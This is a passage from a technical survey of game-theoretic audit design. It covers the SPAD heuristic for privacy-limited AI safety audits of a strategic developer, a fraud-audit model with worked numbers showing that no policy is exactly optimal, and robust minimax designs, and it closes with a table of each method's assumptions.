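3. Change each share and each budget by a tiny amount, recalculate the reply, and record how the gap changes.
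4. Move the whole policy a short way in the direction that shrinks the gap fastest, then adjust it so that the shares add up to 1 and the budgets stay within the total.
5. Repeat until the policy barely changes, or for at most 200 rounds.

In the experiments, SPAD ran from five random starting points and kept the best result. This makes a bad local optimum less likely but doesn't rule one out. Burnat and Davidson call the algorithm a heuristic for local improvement and don't claim that it finds the best audit.

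The third step accounts for two effects of raising an area's observability. The evaluator sees more of the harm that remains there, and the developer does more work in that area. At the even split in the three-area example, the first effect shrinks the gap at a rate of 0.84 per unit of observability and the second at a rate of 0.47, before weighting by importance. If the developer has reached its spending limit, more work in one area means less in the others, so the second effect changes the work in every area. At policies where the developer is just about to reach its limit or abandon an area, the gap may have a kink, where the direction of fastest improvement isn't well defined.

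Burnat and Davidson tested SPAD on simulated audits with a fully strategic developer, averaging over 50 random seeds. These are the reductions in the gap when the total privacy budget was at least 0.5:

| Importance of the areas | Compared with | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Even split | 5–14% |
| Unequal | Even split | 20–44% |
| Unequal | Split in proportion to importance | 13–20% |

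With the tightest privacy budget, 0.1, all the policies did about equally well.

Burnat and Davidson interpret the last row as the value of anticipating the developer's reply. The comparison doesn't isolate that value, because an evaluator that ignored the reply could also beat a proportional split. In the three-area example, the proportional split gives a gap of 2.73. An evaluator that wrongly assumed the developer would never mitigate anything would put both resources into area 1, because concentrating them makes the most important harm easiest to observe. Its gap would be 2.09, which is 24% lower. A better comparison would use a rival policy that has the same optimiser but treats the developer's work as fixed.

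The percentages also describe the gap, not true harm, which fell by much less than the gap in the earlier example. To use SPAD, a regulator would have to estimate the developer's costs, baseline harms and spending limit. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that simpler rules might be more practical for a regulator with little technical capacity.

### When no policy is exactly the best

The linear programs assumed that an indifferent developer does what the evaluator prefers. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, which studies fraud in benefit claims and credit applications rather than AI, assumes the opposite. Its evaluator is an agency that pays applicants according to the type they report. It announces how often it will audit each type of claim, and the applicants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency.

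One example has two types of applicant, low and high, in equal numbers. The agency pays 1 for a low claim and 2 for a high one. It values an honest low applicant at 3, an honest high applicant at 4 and a low applicant posing as high at zero. An audit costs the agency 1, and an applicant caught lying pays a penalty of 4.

If the agency audits a share $p$ of high claims, a low applicant gets 1 by being honest and $2-4p$ on average by lying, so it lies if $p$ is below 1/4. The agency's average value per applicant is

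$$\tfrac12(3-1) + \tfrac12(4-2-p) = 2 - \tfrac{p}{2}$$

if everyone is honest, and

$$\tfrac12(0-2+4p-p) + \tfrac12(4-2-p) = p$$

if the low applicants lie.

| High claims audited | Low applicants | Agency's value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Lie | 0.20 |
| 25% | Are indifferent, and lie in the worst case | 0.25 |
| 26% | Are honest | 1.87 |
| 30% | Are honest | 1.85 |

As the audit rate falls towards 25%, the value rises towards 1.875, but at exactly 25% it drops to 0.25. No rate is therefore exactly optimal, because the agency could improve on any rate above 25% by choosing one slightly closer to 25%.

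The agency can get as close to 1.875 as it likes, but it shouldn't get too close unless it is sure of its figures. If it audits 25.1% of high claims and the penalty turns out to be 3.9 instead of 4, low applicants lie and the value falls to about 0.24. Auditing 30% lowers the value by only 0.025 and keeps applicants honest as long as the penalty is above about 3.33.

With many types, a near-optimal policy is still quick to find, because a liar's expected payoff depends on the type it claims to be and not on its true type. All liars therefore favour the same false claims. Types with low payments lie and the rest are honest. It is enough to consider policies with a single favoured false claim, so each candidate outcome is defined by the lowest honest type and the type that the liars claim to be. With $m$ types there are roughly $m^2/2$ such pairs, and the algorithm checks two policies for most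 of them, one at each end of the range that produces that outcome. For 100 types, it checks about 10,000 policies. Running totals make each check fast, so the total time grows as $m^2$. No method could do much better, since the time needed to read the table of the agency's values also grows as $m^2$.

If the agency doesn't know the mix of applicants, it can learn by trying these candidate policies over many rounds. Its average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds roughly halves the shortfall. This approach suits a benefits office better than an AI evaluator who runs a few tests a year.

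### Why adapting to the reports brings no gain

An agency could also wait to see how many applicants claim each type before it sets its audit rates. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* proves that waiting doesn't improve the best value the agency can approach if penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments and the population is so large that no single applicant changes the overall pattern of claims.

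Under the first assumption, an applicant cares only about the audit rates that finally apply. Any equilibrium under an adaptive policy is therefore also an equilibrium when the agency announces those rates in advance. Adapting can still rule out bad equilibria, for instance if the agency threatens to audit everyone when the pattern of claims looks wrong. But a fixed policy can do almost as well by slightly raising the right audit rates, as in the move from 25% to 26%. The second assumption ensures that this works with more than two types.

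The first assumption clearly fails when the developers are a few large AI companies. One company's results may be all the evidence the evaluator has, so the company knows that its conduct will influence what the evaluator does next. The theorem therefore doesn't show that evaluators should avoid adapting safety tests to earlier results.

A version with a fixed audit budget shows why spare capacity can be valuable. In the two-type game with 1,000 applicants, an agency that can do at most 250 audits can't prevent an equilibrium in which everyone claims to be high. With a little more capacity, it can prevent this by promising to use the full budget if too many high claims arrive. When the applicants are honest, only 500 of them claim to be high and the agency audits about 125, so it needs about twice the capacity it normally uses. An AI evaluator might also deter a developer partly through tests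 it could run but usually doesn't.

The paper also proves that higher penalties never hurt the agency, whereas small fines slightly increased harm in the two-area example. The results differ because safety tests find failures that a larger fine doesn't repair. The agency collects the penalty, so if the penalty doubles, it can halve its audits without changing its expected income or the applicants' incentives. An evaluator who halves its safety tests finds fewer failures.

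### Planning for several possible developers

An evaluator who knows nothing about the developer's motives can still compute a minimax design with one linear program. In the two-area example, the program minimises $z$ subject to $6(1-p) \le z$ and $3p \le z$, which gives $p = 2/3$ and a worst-case harm of 2. The developer's gains don't appear in the program, so the evaluator doesn't need to consider developer types.

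An evaluator with partial knowledge of the developer's gains can guarantee less harm than one with none. Suppose the evaluator knows that the developer's gain in A is between a half and three-quarters of its gain in B. A developer at the lower end switches from skimping on A to skimping on B when the evaluator tests A more than a third of the time, and one at the upper end switches at three-sevenths (about 43%). Testing A slightly more than 43% of the time therefore makes every developer in the range skimp on B, and the harm is about 1.29, compared with 1 under exact knowledge and 2 under none.

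The calculation is easy here because only the most extreme developer matters. With more areas, the worst type of developer can vary with the policy. If there are only a few types, the evaluator can still find an exact answer by solving a linear program for each combination of replies, but the number of programs grows as before.

Burnat and Davidson propose a robust version of their audit, which minimises the largest gap over a set $\Theta$ of developer types:

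$$\min_{\pi,\,\varepsilon}\ \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\ B_w(\pi,\varepsilon;\theta).$$

Here $B_w$ is the observability gap, and a type $\theta$ specifies the developer's spending limit and how rationally it responds. For a given policy and a short list of types, the evaluator can calculate each type's response and find the worst type. Finding the best policy is harder because the problem is already non-convex with one type, and with several it has extra kinks wherever the worst type changes.

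Burnat and Davidson suggest alternating between improving the policy and finding a new worst-case type, but they have no proof that this converges and no bound on how far the result could be from optimal. If $\Theta$ is infinite, the evaluator has to work with a sample of types, and its guarantee may not hold for developers outside that sample. Before announcing its chosen policy, an evaluator could at least calculate how it performs against many plausible developers. This could expose a policy that works only for the developer it was designed for, though it wouldn't show that a policy is optimal.

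### The assumptions behind each method

| Assumption | What it makes possible | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One developer with known payoffs and a short list of replies | An exact optimum from one linear program per reply | The work can grow exponentially with the number of types, and the general problem is NP-hard |
| Payoffs depend only on the neglected area and whether the evaluator tests it | One coverage probability per area, instead of one for every test plan | The evaluator may have to consider whole plans, which can number in the trillions |
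| Each reviewer tests one area at a time | Random plans that achieve any coverages the linear program recommends | Those coverages may be impossible, and finding the best achievable ones can be NP-hard |
| Each unit of mitigation costs more and removes less harm than the last | A unique reply, which the KKT conditions identify exactly | The conditions may identify a reply that isn't the developer's best, for example if work in an area has a large start-up cost |
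| An indifferent developer does what the evaluator prefers | A policy that is exactly optimal | There may be no exact optimum, and the evaluator should leave a margin |
| A very large population, with penalties rising no faster in proportion than payments | Fixed audit rates that do as well as adaptive ones | Adapting to the results may help |
| The possible developers form a short, complete list | The worst case for any given policy | The policy has no guarantee against a developer missing from the list |
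| The evaluator, or someone it trusts, controls how the audit releases its statistics | SPAD can improve the audit | The developer can make the statistics useless, and SPAD is then solving the wrong game |
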